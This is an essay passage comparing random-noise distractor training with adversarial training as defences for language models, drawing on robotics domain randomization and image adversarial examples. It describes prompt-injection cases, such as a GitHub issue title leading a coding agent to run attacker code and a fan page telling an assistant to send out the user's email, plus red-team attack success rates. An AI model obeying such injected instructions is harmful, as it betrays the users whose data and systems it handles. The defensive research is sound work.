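# Does training language models on exaggerated noise make them resist adversarial distractors?

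## Noise, distractors and attacks: what is being compared

Distractor training fine-tunes a language model on tasks whose input contains irrelevant or misleading text, in the hope that the model learns to ignore such text. It resembles domain randomization, a robotics method in which engineers train a robot in simulations with randomly varied properties, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Engineers often make the simulated variation wider than anything the robot will meet. Researchers disagree about whether the same exaggeration would help a language model resist text written deliberately to mislead it. Much of the disagreement is about how similar random irrelevant text is to a deliberate attack.

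### What a language model reads

A language model produces its answer from a single stretch of text called its context. This usually starts with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out what the application is for, followed by the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents, web pages or emails the software has added. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security problems of language models to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. Only the wording of a sentence and the markers around it show whether it came from the user or from a web page.

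Much of the added text comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents to help a model answer. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software first cuts a document collection into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too, fetches the chunks that match it best and typically puts them into the prompt. The model then writes its answer.

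A passage can match a question well without answering it. *ARMOR* (2026) classified the top three passages that a standard retriever returned for three sets of multi-step questions, and a significant fraction were either unrelated to the question or related but inessential. So a model in ordinary use receives a lot of text it doesn't need, even when nobody is attacking it.

Prompt injection exploits the same arrangement. An attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker opened an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub with a specially written title, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. The user in such a case is innocent and often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get round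 the model's restrictions.

Developers have three main ways to change how a model handles such text after pre-training, the first phase, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters so that those answers become more probable. For distractor training, that means pairing a cluttered context with the answer a careful reader would give.
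- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer needs a way to score answers but no finished answer to copy.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, and pushes their probabilities apart. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues prefer the answer that does what the user asked and reject the one that does what the injected text asked.

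Any of these methods can use random clutter or deliberate attacks as its material.

### One question, five contexts

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates faulty retrieval with the question "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?" The answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Suppose the context contains one passage with this answer, alongside one of the following.

| | Added text | Noise or adversarial? |
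| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Passages drawn at random, such as an article on the band Nirvana and another on sheep farming | Noise |
| (b) | A general history of Pink Floyd that never mentions which album has "Time" | Noise |
| (c) | Album notes in which an editor has left the remark "Output as JSON" | Noise |
| (d) | A passage that places "Time" on the album *Wish You Were Here* | Depends on where it came from |
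| (e) | A fan page on which an attacker has written that the assistant must first send the user's email address to a certain account | Adversarial |

Noise is variation drawn at random and not chosen to cause an error. An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or wrote to make the system fail. Both definitions depend on the text's origin, so the same sentence can be either noise or an attack.

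The history of Pink Floyd is a hard negative distractor, meaning text that resembles the question or the evidence but doesn't give the answer. Such text can lower scores much more than random text does. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a set of models on eleven benchmarks, first clean and then with added text. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with a random chat history and to 48.0 with a hard negative distractor. Lee and colleagues had a language model write the hard negatives to suit each question, so they were not random. But nobody adjusted them to the particular model under test, as an attacker would.

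The stray "Output as JSON" comes from *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected editors' notes, user-interface leftovers and side remarks in emails that are harmless but happen to read like orders. Of the noise in the table, this kind most resembles prompt injection. A model can set aside the article on Nirvana by judging its relevance. The editor's remark poses a different problem because, like the attacker's text on the fan page, it sits inside a relevant document and has the form of an instruction.

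Researchers classify false-answer passages in different ways. *NOVA* (2026) describes them as adversarially designed. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) treats them as a kind of retrieval noise and attributes them to inaccuracies in the database. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) creates them by replacing key names in a correct passage with randomly chosen names of the same type, which makes them noise in the strict sense. Attackers also plant false documents, which NIST calls knowledge base poisoning. The same passage with a wrong album title therefore counts as noise if the title was swapped at random and as an attack if someone planted it.

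Tu and colleagues replaced retrieved documents with passages that were unrelated, on the same subject, or gave a false answer, then tested two small models of about three billion parameters. The passages giving a false answer did the most damage. Same-subject passages were less harmful, but accuracy still fell below 40% of its original level when they replaced every document.

### Two training objectives

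Write x for a clean input (the question with its useful passage), y for the right answer and δ for a disturbance, here the added text. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training on random noise then aims at this:

> choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x, y) and over randomly drawn δ, of L(θ; x + δ, y)

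Training on worst cases aims at this:

> choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest L(θ; x + δ, y) that any δ in the set Δ can cause

A model has average-case or worst-case robustness if it does well by the corresponding measure. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) credits the worst-case formula to Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2018. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that finding the largest loss exactly is generally infeasible. In practice, developers therefore search for inputs on which the current model does badly and train it on those, which is called adversarial training.

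A claim of worst-case robustness means little unless its author specifies Δ, the set of allowed disturbances. In image recognition, Δ is often defined by a limit on how far each pixel may change. Text has no such natural limit. Chen and colleagues let the attacker put any wording into the untrusted material, but assume the attacker cannot alter the user's request or escape the part of the context that the software has marked as data.

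A model can do well on average and badly in the worst case. If ten out of a million possible added passages make the model name the wrong album, a tester who draws passages at random will see about one failure in 100,000 trials, and the model will look nearly perfect. An attacker who can find any one of the ten will succeed every time. Training on randomly drawn passages does little to fix this, because a run with 20,000 of them would include none of the ten about four times in five.

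*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also gives a geometric reason for images, in terms of vectors. A simple classifier might add up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, with all the weights the same size but differing in sign. If every pixel changes by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) as far as one pixel could move it alone. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels, and the total moves 10,000 times as far as one pixel could move it. This is 100 times the effect of the random noise, though no pixel has changed by more. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, start from the same contrast in real classifiers, which tolerate random noise fairly well but fail under chosen disturbances.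 Unlike the counting argument, this arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to passages of text.

A model with a low worst-case loss over Δ also has a low average loss on noise drawn from Δ, because an average can't exceed a maximum, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss. Worst-case training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). That paper proposes a compromise in which the model must withstand most disturbances but may fail on a small proportion. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same compromise as a bridge between an accurate but brittle approach and a robust but conservative one. The compromise seems sensible for natural noise but is much less attractive against an attacker, who will look for the disturbances on which the model fails.

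### How noise can be exaggerated

Exaggerated noise is training noise that is stronger, more frequent or more varied than what the system will meet in use. Ordinary retrieval already returns many useless passages, so a training set with a few irrelevant documents per question may not count as exaggerated. A developer can exaggerate noise by changing four things.

Strength is how much a single disturbance affects the model. For images, it is measured by the size of the change to the pixels. For text, it could be the fraction of garbled characters or how closely a passage resembles the question. Lee and colleagues report scores suggesting that this resemblance matters more than the mere presence of a passage. Strength can increase only so far before the text stops being noise. A developer who keeps only the passages that fool the current model has begun adversarial training.

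The share of training examples that contain noise is a separate choice. Lee and colleagues built a training set from four kinds of example: a question alone, with a hint, with a distractor, and with both. Tu and colleagues vary a related quantity, the probability that a defective document replaces each retrieved one, from 0 to 1 in their tests.

The number of distractors in one context can also grow. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reports that performance did not deteriorate as more random documents were added to the one containing the answer, which surprised the researchers. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, measured losses from a random document. The models and tasks differ, and I don't expect either result to hold for random text in general.

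Variety is the number of different kinds of disturbance. Su and colleagues keep a pool of over 40 instruction-like fragments and draw three for each test item, which allows about 10,000 combinations or more. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) distinguishes seven types of noise in RAG and classes three as beneficial, so more variety does not always mean more difficulty.

These choices are largely independent, and "more noise" can refer to any of them. A context with sixteen random encyclopedia articles may contain nothing that resembles an instruction. If attacks depend on instructions, adding another sixteen articles doesn't make the training more like those attacks.

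### Counting successful attacks

Studies of noise mostly report accuracy, which is an average. Studies of attacks report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. Whether an attack has succeeded can be hard to judge. One benchmark that Chen and colleagues use counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the model's answer, even inside another word, so "cat" would match "indicate". When they checked 1,024 outputs by hand, they found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks.

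An attacker can usually try more than once, so a success rate is incomplete without the number of attempts it covers. Success within k attempts means that at least one of the k attempts worked, and a rate "at 800" is the share of cases in which at least one of 800 attempts did. In its September 2026 report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives success rates both per attempt and within 200 attempts for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning switched on and no special safeguards, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 2.68% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario, so the weaknesses must be concentrated in some of them.

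The rate also depends on the attacker. A stronger version of the same tool, trained longer on more diverse attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model and broke all 40 scenarios. Because a fixed list of old attacks can make a model look much safer than it is, security researchers put most weight on adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defended model by observing its responses.

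### Three views

Researchers could draw three conclusions about how to make a model resist such an attacker. The first is that training on wide random variation is enough, because a model that has learned to ignore sufficiently strong and varied clutter will ignore an attack in the same way. The second is that training must search for inputs on which the current model fails, because random sampling will almost never produce them. The third is that protection must come from outside training, and that developers should, as NIST suggests, design systems on the assumption that prompt injection remains possible.

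## The case for wide random variation

The best evidence for the view that wide random variation is enough comes from robotics. Trials on a real robot are slow. In a 1994 experiment, a controller that steered a small robot clear of obstacles took 65 hours to develop. Simulation is faster, but every simulation differs from reality, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. A controller that does well in simulation may therefore rely on something the real world lacks. One way to narrow the gap is to make the simulation more accurate. Supporters of random variation prefer to leave the simulation crude and vary it until a controller can no longer rely on its errors.

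### Jakobi's hypothesis

Jakobi (1997) worked out this idea in detail in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, using artificial evolution to train neural-network controllers. A program scored a population of controllers in simulation, combined and mutated the better ones, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

Jakobi divided the contents of a simulation into two groups. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and world that the designer has chosen to model and that the controller may rely on, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The implementation aspects are everything else the simulation needs to run, none of which exists in reality. They can be hard to spot. Suppose a real sensor pointed in a certain direction returns some value between 0 and 13. The simulation has to pick a value, and if it always picks 7, a controller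 may come to depend on that. The range is part of the base set, but the choice of 7 is an implementation aspect.

The designer varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them will succeed in some trials and fail in others. Evolution keeps the controllers with the best average over several trials, so it favours those that ignore the implementation aspects. The controller has to use the base set, so it must tolerate small errors in how those features are modelled. The designer therefore varies them by roughly the amount that the model might be wrong. If they varied much more than that, no good controller would evolve, because it would have nothing reliable to use.

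The noise also has to vary between trials, because controllers can come to rely on noise that is the same every time. In a 1995 comparison, Jakobi and two colleagues evolved controllers that exploited such noise and then failed on the real robot.

Jakobi first tested the method on the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and at a T-junction had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. After a certain distance it moved the robot out of one straight corridor and into the middle of another, facing the wall. Behind the robot, the simulation then had a solid wall where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. They were at their maximum in some trials and low or random in others. The evolved controller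 succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

For the second test, a robot with a camera had to drive to a white triangle and avoid a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Sussex researchers had earlier evolved controllers for this task on the real robot, which were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi didn't model the lamps. His simulation guaranteed only that a pixel aimed at a shape returned 14 to 15 and one aimed at a bare wall 0 to 13, and the way it generated values within those ranges varied from trial to trial. The resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lamps. Heavy variation also requires a learner that can cope with it, since Jakobi had first tried the type of network used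 in the earlier experiments, and it failed to produce a reliable controller in run after run.

### Random textures and clutter

Jakobi's two controllers had 10 and 47 neurons. Twenty years later, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried the same approach on a deep network that estimates an object's position from a camera image. They trained it on crude computer-generated pictures of a table. In every picture, each surface had a new random colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The lights and the camera position also changed, and up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table.

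On 480 photographs of a real table, the detectors located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. The gap was small enough for practical use. A robot guided by two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues then removed one kind of variation at a time. Without irrelevant objects in training, the average error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, though the error for an object alone on the table barely changed. Without random pixel noise, the error in clutter rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 cm. Performance also fell significantly when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. These comparisons support random variation, but they also show that the kind matters, because a network trained with pixel noise but no irrelevant objects would have performed poorly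 in clutter.

The training transferred to some extent between kinds of clutter. Using a detector trained to find a can of Spam among geometric blocks, the robot picked the can out from other groceries in 9 of 10 trials. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) trained a grasping system on objects that a program had assembled from up to 15 random pieces. Most of these objects were unlike anything in a shop or kitchen, but the system still succeeded in 80% of its attempts to grasp real objects.

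### Automatic domain randomization

In all this work, an engineer had to choose how widely each property should vary. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that too little noise is pointless and too much makes the learning fail. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, using a method called automatic domain randomization. They wanted a five-fingered robot hand to solve the puzzle after training only in simulation.

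1. Training starts in a single simulation based on measurements of the real robot. Each property, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, has a lower and an upper limit, and at first the two coincide.
2. For ordinary training, the program draws every property at random from between its limits and lets the controller practise.
3. From time to time the program picks one property, sets it exactly at one of its limits, draws the others as usual and records how well the controller does.
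4. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the limit moves back inwards.
5. The program repeats this for as long as training lasts, so the task keeps getting harder as the controller improves.

This procedure responds to the controller's performance. When the controller fails at a limit, the program makes such cases rarer, whereas adversarial training would add more of them. The team also borrowed a technique in which a trained adversary disturbs the robot during training, but replaced the adversary with random networks.

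The ranges widened until simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity in a laboratory stays at about 9.8 metres per second squared, so varying it this much is exaggerated noise.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the effect of width using an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times. They measured width as the average logarithm of the ranges, so a higher number means wider ranges.

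| Training | Width of ranges | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges set by hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the manually set ranges and the "large" automatic ones, because both controllers trained for about 14 days with otherwise identical settings. They did almost equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the controller trained with wider ranges had about five times as many successes. The rest of the table is weaker evidence for wide ranges because the controllers with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Each score on the real hand is also an average of only ten trials.

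Solving the Rubik's cube was harder. The best controller solved scrambles needing 15 face rotations in 60% of trials and scrambles needing 26, the most any cube can require, in 20%. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero. A controller trained with ranges of random variation set by hand never got halfway through the 26-rotation scramble.

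In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the OpenAI team then disturbed the hand in ways that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several rotations and flips under every condition, though it fell short of its best performance. The team published no success rates for these tests, but the results suggest that broad training can help with disturbances nobody listed in advance, which is what someone defending a language model against distractors would want.

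### Why memory matters

A controller could cope with varied conditions by moving in one way that works in all of them, or by adjusting to the conditions it is in. The Rubik's cube controller did at least some adjusting. Its network had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when Akkaya and colleagues wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed down again before recovering. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a run, but were right more than 80% of the time after the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds.

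Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical account of this in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds. At the start of each episode, or training run, the program draws one world at random, and the controller must act without being told which one. They assume training finds the controller with the best average reward over the whole set. The sim-to-real gap is how much less reward this controller earns in the real world than an ideal controller built for that world.

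The core of the argument is short. Suppose that some controller with memory can learn about its surroundings as it goes, and loses at most C in every world. The controller with the best average reward then has an average loss of at most C too. Losses can't be negative, so if there are M equally likely worlds, its loss in any one of them is at most M times C. Chen, Hu and colleagues then calculate how small C can be, and obtain this limit for an episode of H steps, up to a constant factor:

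> gap ≤ D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

Here D is an upper bound on the average time needed to get from any situation to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so in an episode 100 times as long, the loss per step is about a tenth as large, ignoring the logarithm. If the worlds are easy to tell apart, the total loss grows even more slowly. Memory is essential because a controller without it can't learn which world it is in and may repeat the same mistake at every step.

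The result holds only if the real world is one of the simulated worlds and stays the same throughout the episode. The controller must also be able to recover from any situation, because it could otherwise lose the whole reward through a single irreversible mistake. When the set of worlds is infinite, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and similar worlds must give similar results. The limit weakens in proportion as that chance falls.

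These conditions fit the Rubik's cube hand reasonably well, but the formula's limit on losses is too loose to predict its performance. With only 100 worlds, M³ is a million, so an episode would need to last more than a million steps before that limit fell below losing everything. The known results also assume a finite set of actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range, as *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) points out.

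The theory doesn't directly support exaggeration either. It favors ranges that include the real conditions, and adding more simulated environments weakens its guarantee. The practical reason to widen the range is that engineers don't know the real conditions exactly. For example, if the simulator omits a source of friction, a controller that has handled exaggerated friction from other sources may handle that too.

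### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomization is now standard for teaching humanoid robots to walk and move their whole bodies, according to *FADA* (2026). The usual practice still resembles Jakobi's. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, re-randomizes most of its physical properties at the start of each episode. *Imagine2Real* (2026) randomly shoves the simulated robot every one to five seconds and varies the mass of the object it handles from 50 grams to 1.5 kilograms. In *AdaptManip* (2026), a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, lifted and delivered objects using controllers with no further tuning on the real robot.

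*LocoFormer* (2025) takes exaggerated variation furthest. Its designers generated many kinds of two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels, and drastically varied their weight distribution, joint limits and motor settings. A single controller then operated real robots it had never encountered in training. It also kept adapting over several seconds when the designers doubled the ranges used in training. The controller is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and it can draw on a long record of its earlier attempts, including falls.

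*ZEST* (2026), which teaches robots athletic movements, varied masses only slightly because too much variation can make a controller overcautious or too aggressive. *FADA* also warns about overcaution.

### From robots to contexts

To apply Jakobi's method to a language model, a developer would first have to decide what the model may rely on. In the Pink Floyd example, this would be the system prompt, the user's question, the passage that names the album, and the markers that show which text came from outside. The developer could vary these a little, for instance by rewording the question or adding typos to the passage, as long as they stayed reliable. The question must always state what the user wants, the passage must support the right answer, and the markers must be in the right places.

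The rest of the context would be an implementation aspect, including the number of other passages, their subject, language, order and layout, and any commands they contain. One training example might have thirty articles on sheep farming, another a page of garbled characters, and a third a demand to reply in Portuguese or delete a file. The right answer would be *The Dark Side of the Moon* every time. Since obeying a command in a passage would never help, the model would do best by answering the user's question and ignoring the commands. A version of automatic domain randomization could add more clutter, or make the clutter more like the question, whenever accuracy passed a threshold. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has already applied the general method to agents that use software tools.

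Supporters of wide random variation argue that it can protect a model even if training almost never includes the few passages that cause a failure. Such passages work because the model still responds to something in the added text. Jakobi's controller worked under the real lamps without having trained on them because it had stopped using the features they disturbed. Similarly, a model that never follows instructions in a retrieved passage would be safe from instructions it had never seen.

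I think this is a good argument, but it holds only if training removes the dependence completely. Jakobi warned that the method works only if the varied cases have nothing in common that the learner could use. Randomly chosen commands may well have something in common, such as being irrelevant to the user's question. A model could then learn to ignore irrelevant commands and still obey one that seems to belong to the task.

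Relevant and irrelevant input are also easier to separate in robotics. A controller looking for a triangle can ignore the floor entirely, but a language model has to read retrieved text because it contains the answer, and an attacker can put a command in the same passage that names the album.

The analogy's largest assumption is that the source of the disturbance has no interest in the outcome. Friction doesn't increase because a robot handles it badly. Even the researcher with the plush giraffe wasn't searching for the one poke that would make the hand drop the cube, and whether a robot withstands pushes chosen to topple it is a separate question. An adaptive attacker will look for the wording that training missed. The guarantee from Chen, Hu and colleagues covers the least favourable world in a finite set, but it weakens as the set grows, and there are so many possible passages that it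 would be too weak to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that the controller can recover from its mistakes. A robot hand can often correct a wrong turn of the cube, but an assistant can't take back an email that sent someone's private data to an attacker.

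## The case for training on worst cases

In the robotics experiments, the engineers did not choose disturbances to make the robot fail. Supporters of worst-case training think this matters more than how widely the engineers varied the simulation. They want training to include a search for inputs that make the model fail, and their classic evidence is a small experiment on handwritten digits.

### The 2014 control experiment

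In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a neural network on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The network misread about 1% of ordinary test images. They then attacked it with their fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the network's loss, then shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises it. When ε was a quarter of the range from black to white, people could still read the digits easily, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong.

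Training on noisy images might help a network resist an attack. The researchers compared training on the attack itself with training on two kinds of random noise, neither of which changed any pixel by more than the attack did.

| Training | Error on attack images |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise: every pixel shifted by exactly ε, up or down at random | 86.2% |
| Noise: every pixel shifted by a random amount between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
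| Half clean images, half attack images | 17.9% |

The fairest comparison is with noise that shifts every pixel by exactly ε, because it differs from the attack only in which pixels get lighter and which get darker. Training on this noise cut the error on attacked digits by about 3 points, whereas training on the attack cut it by more than 70. Training on the attack also slightly reduced the error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. None of the noise was exaggerated, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether much stronger noise would have helped.

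### Why random noise teaches so little

In a linear classifier, like the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, random changes mostly cancel while chosen ones add up. If the classifier's total is its score for the right answer, the two kinds of disturbance change it as follows:

> score after random noise = score + a random amount that averages zero
>
> score after the attack = score − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

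When the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, it got 1.6% of clean images wrong and 99% of attacked ones.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise gives a weak training signal. The noise raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so over many images it changes the weights little. The attack always lowers the score, and by more when the weights are larger, so training on it shrinks every weight the classifier doesn't need.

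*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the output of deep networks bends more sharply along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, which contradicts the idea that they fail by being too linear. The error rates in the control experiment don't depend on that explanation.

Training on random noise can also make a network robust to only a narrow range of noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, added noise of one strength to every training image. The network then did best on noise close to that strength and worse on weaker or stronger noise. Adversarial training avoided this problem because its objective covers every disturbance up to a set limit, but leaving half the training images clean avoided it too. With that change, noise training reached 85.0% accuracy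 on images with blur, snow and other natural defects, against 83.4% for adversarial training. The argument for searching for worst cases is therefore much stronger when there is an attacker than when there are only natural defects.

### The inner and outer loops

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step without becoming robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large one-step attacks had no resistance to an attacker who took several smaller steps. That makes the 17.9% in the control experiment look flattering, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Their own procedure searches harder. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it works like this:

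1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random starting point within the allowed set Δ. Here, no pixel may end up more than 8 brightness levels (out of 255) from its original value.
2. In the inner loop, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel and shift the pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. Bring any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. Do this seven times.
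3. In the outer loop, keep the resulting images fixed and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Move on to the next batch and search again, now against the updated network.

The outer step relies on Danskin's theorem. If the search has found the true worst case and the loss is smooth enough, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but in practice the loss fell steadily. To check the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different images with very similar losses. This suggests that a much worse disturbance is hard to find by following gradients, though one may still exist.

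The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attack. On MNIST, the figures were 98.8% for clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same comparison as the 2014 experiment, with a newer network and stronger attacks. AutoAttack, in the table below, is a standard set of four attacks. The random noise was about four times as strong in the test as in training, and the random-noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean.

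| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under strong random noise | Seconds per pass through the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 30 |

Noise training helped a good deal with noise but not at all with attacks. Adversarial training helped with both, and it beat noise training even on random noise. This result is probably the best single argument for training on worst cases. The table also shows that adversarial training took ten times the computing time and lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

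### What adversarial training costs

The inner loop takes most of the computing time. Each step of the search takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training update, so even a one-step search doubles the total. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attacker, some learned only to give the same answer to every image. The protection also carries over only partly to new images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy under attack was about 25 points higher on training images than on unseen ones.

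Papers on robust networks usually compare them with one another, which makes the loss of clean accuracy easy to underestimate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models, matching the network design where possible. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark.

Bunzel's survey also shows how far the field has come since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% of clean ones, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean images right. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best robust model reaches 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under an attack that may change each pixel by only 4 levels. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification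 and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off. After years of work on a well-defined problem, the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when an attacker makes changes that people barely notice.

For a language model, the most worrying drawback is that worst-case training protects mainly against the kind of disturbance the inner loop searched. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker went a little beyond the limit used in training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reviews other research which found that training against small pixel changes didn't protect networks from rotated or shifted images. For one simple task, researchers have proved that protection against either kind of change doesn't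 carry over to the other. If a developer leaves a kind of disturbance out of Δ, the training may not protect the model against it.

### Between the average and the worst case

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey and colleagues propose a compromise that counts an image as a failure only if more than a small fraction of random disturbances, such as 1%, change the network's answer. They train the network on the most harmful of many random disturbances drawn for each image. For a simple classification problem with d inputs, they prove that the accuracy lost to this requirement shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the accuracy lost to full worst-case robustness does not.

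On CIFAR-10 their network classified 93.82% of clean images correctly, nearly 10 percentage points more than an adversarially trained one. It also resisted at least 99% of random disturbances on 88.55% of images, against 82.32% for the adversarially trained network. Much of that lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Among the images each network classified correctly when clean, the shares are roughly 94% and 98%, so the adversarially trained network did better. The researchers also claimed that their method needed considerably less computation, but Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per pass through the data, twice as long as adversarial training. Against an attack that searched for disturbances that would fool it, the network classified 0.71% of images correctly, slightly fewer than one trained on ordinary random noise.

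Another compromise keeps the noise random but searches for the most harmful kind. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network, a noise generator, to produce the pixel noise that most disrupted the classifier, while training the classifier to withstand it. They left half of each batch clean, drew some of the noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier would stay resistant to it, and periodically started a new generator from scratch. The method set a record for the network design they used on a benchmark of natural defects such as fog and snow, but their noise-trained network was only slightly better than an ordinary one against attacks. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes a method that learns a separate distribution of harmful disturbances for each image. If that distribution narrows to a single point, the method becomes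 ordinary adversarial training.

In the newest version, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for attacks but give the most extreme ones less weight. Compared with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under strong random noise from 77.03% to 80.62% but lowered accuracy under a searched attack from 45.80% to 32.53%, a bad trade-off if the goal is to resist an attacker.

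### Why the search is harder in text

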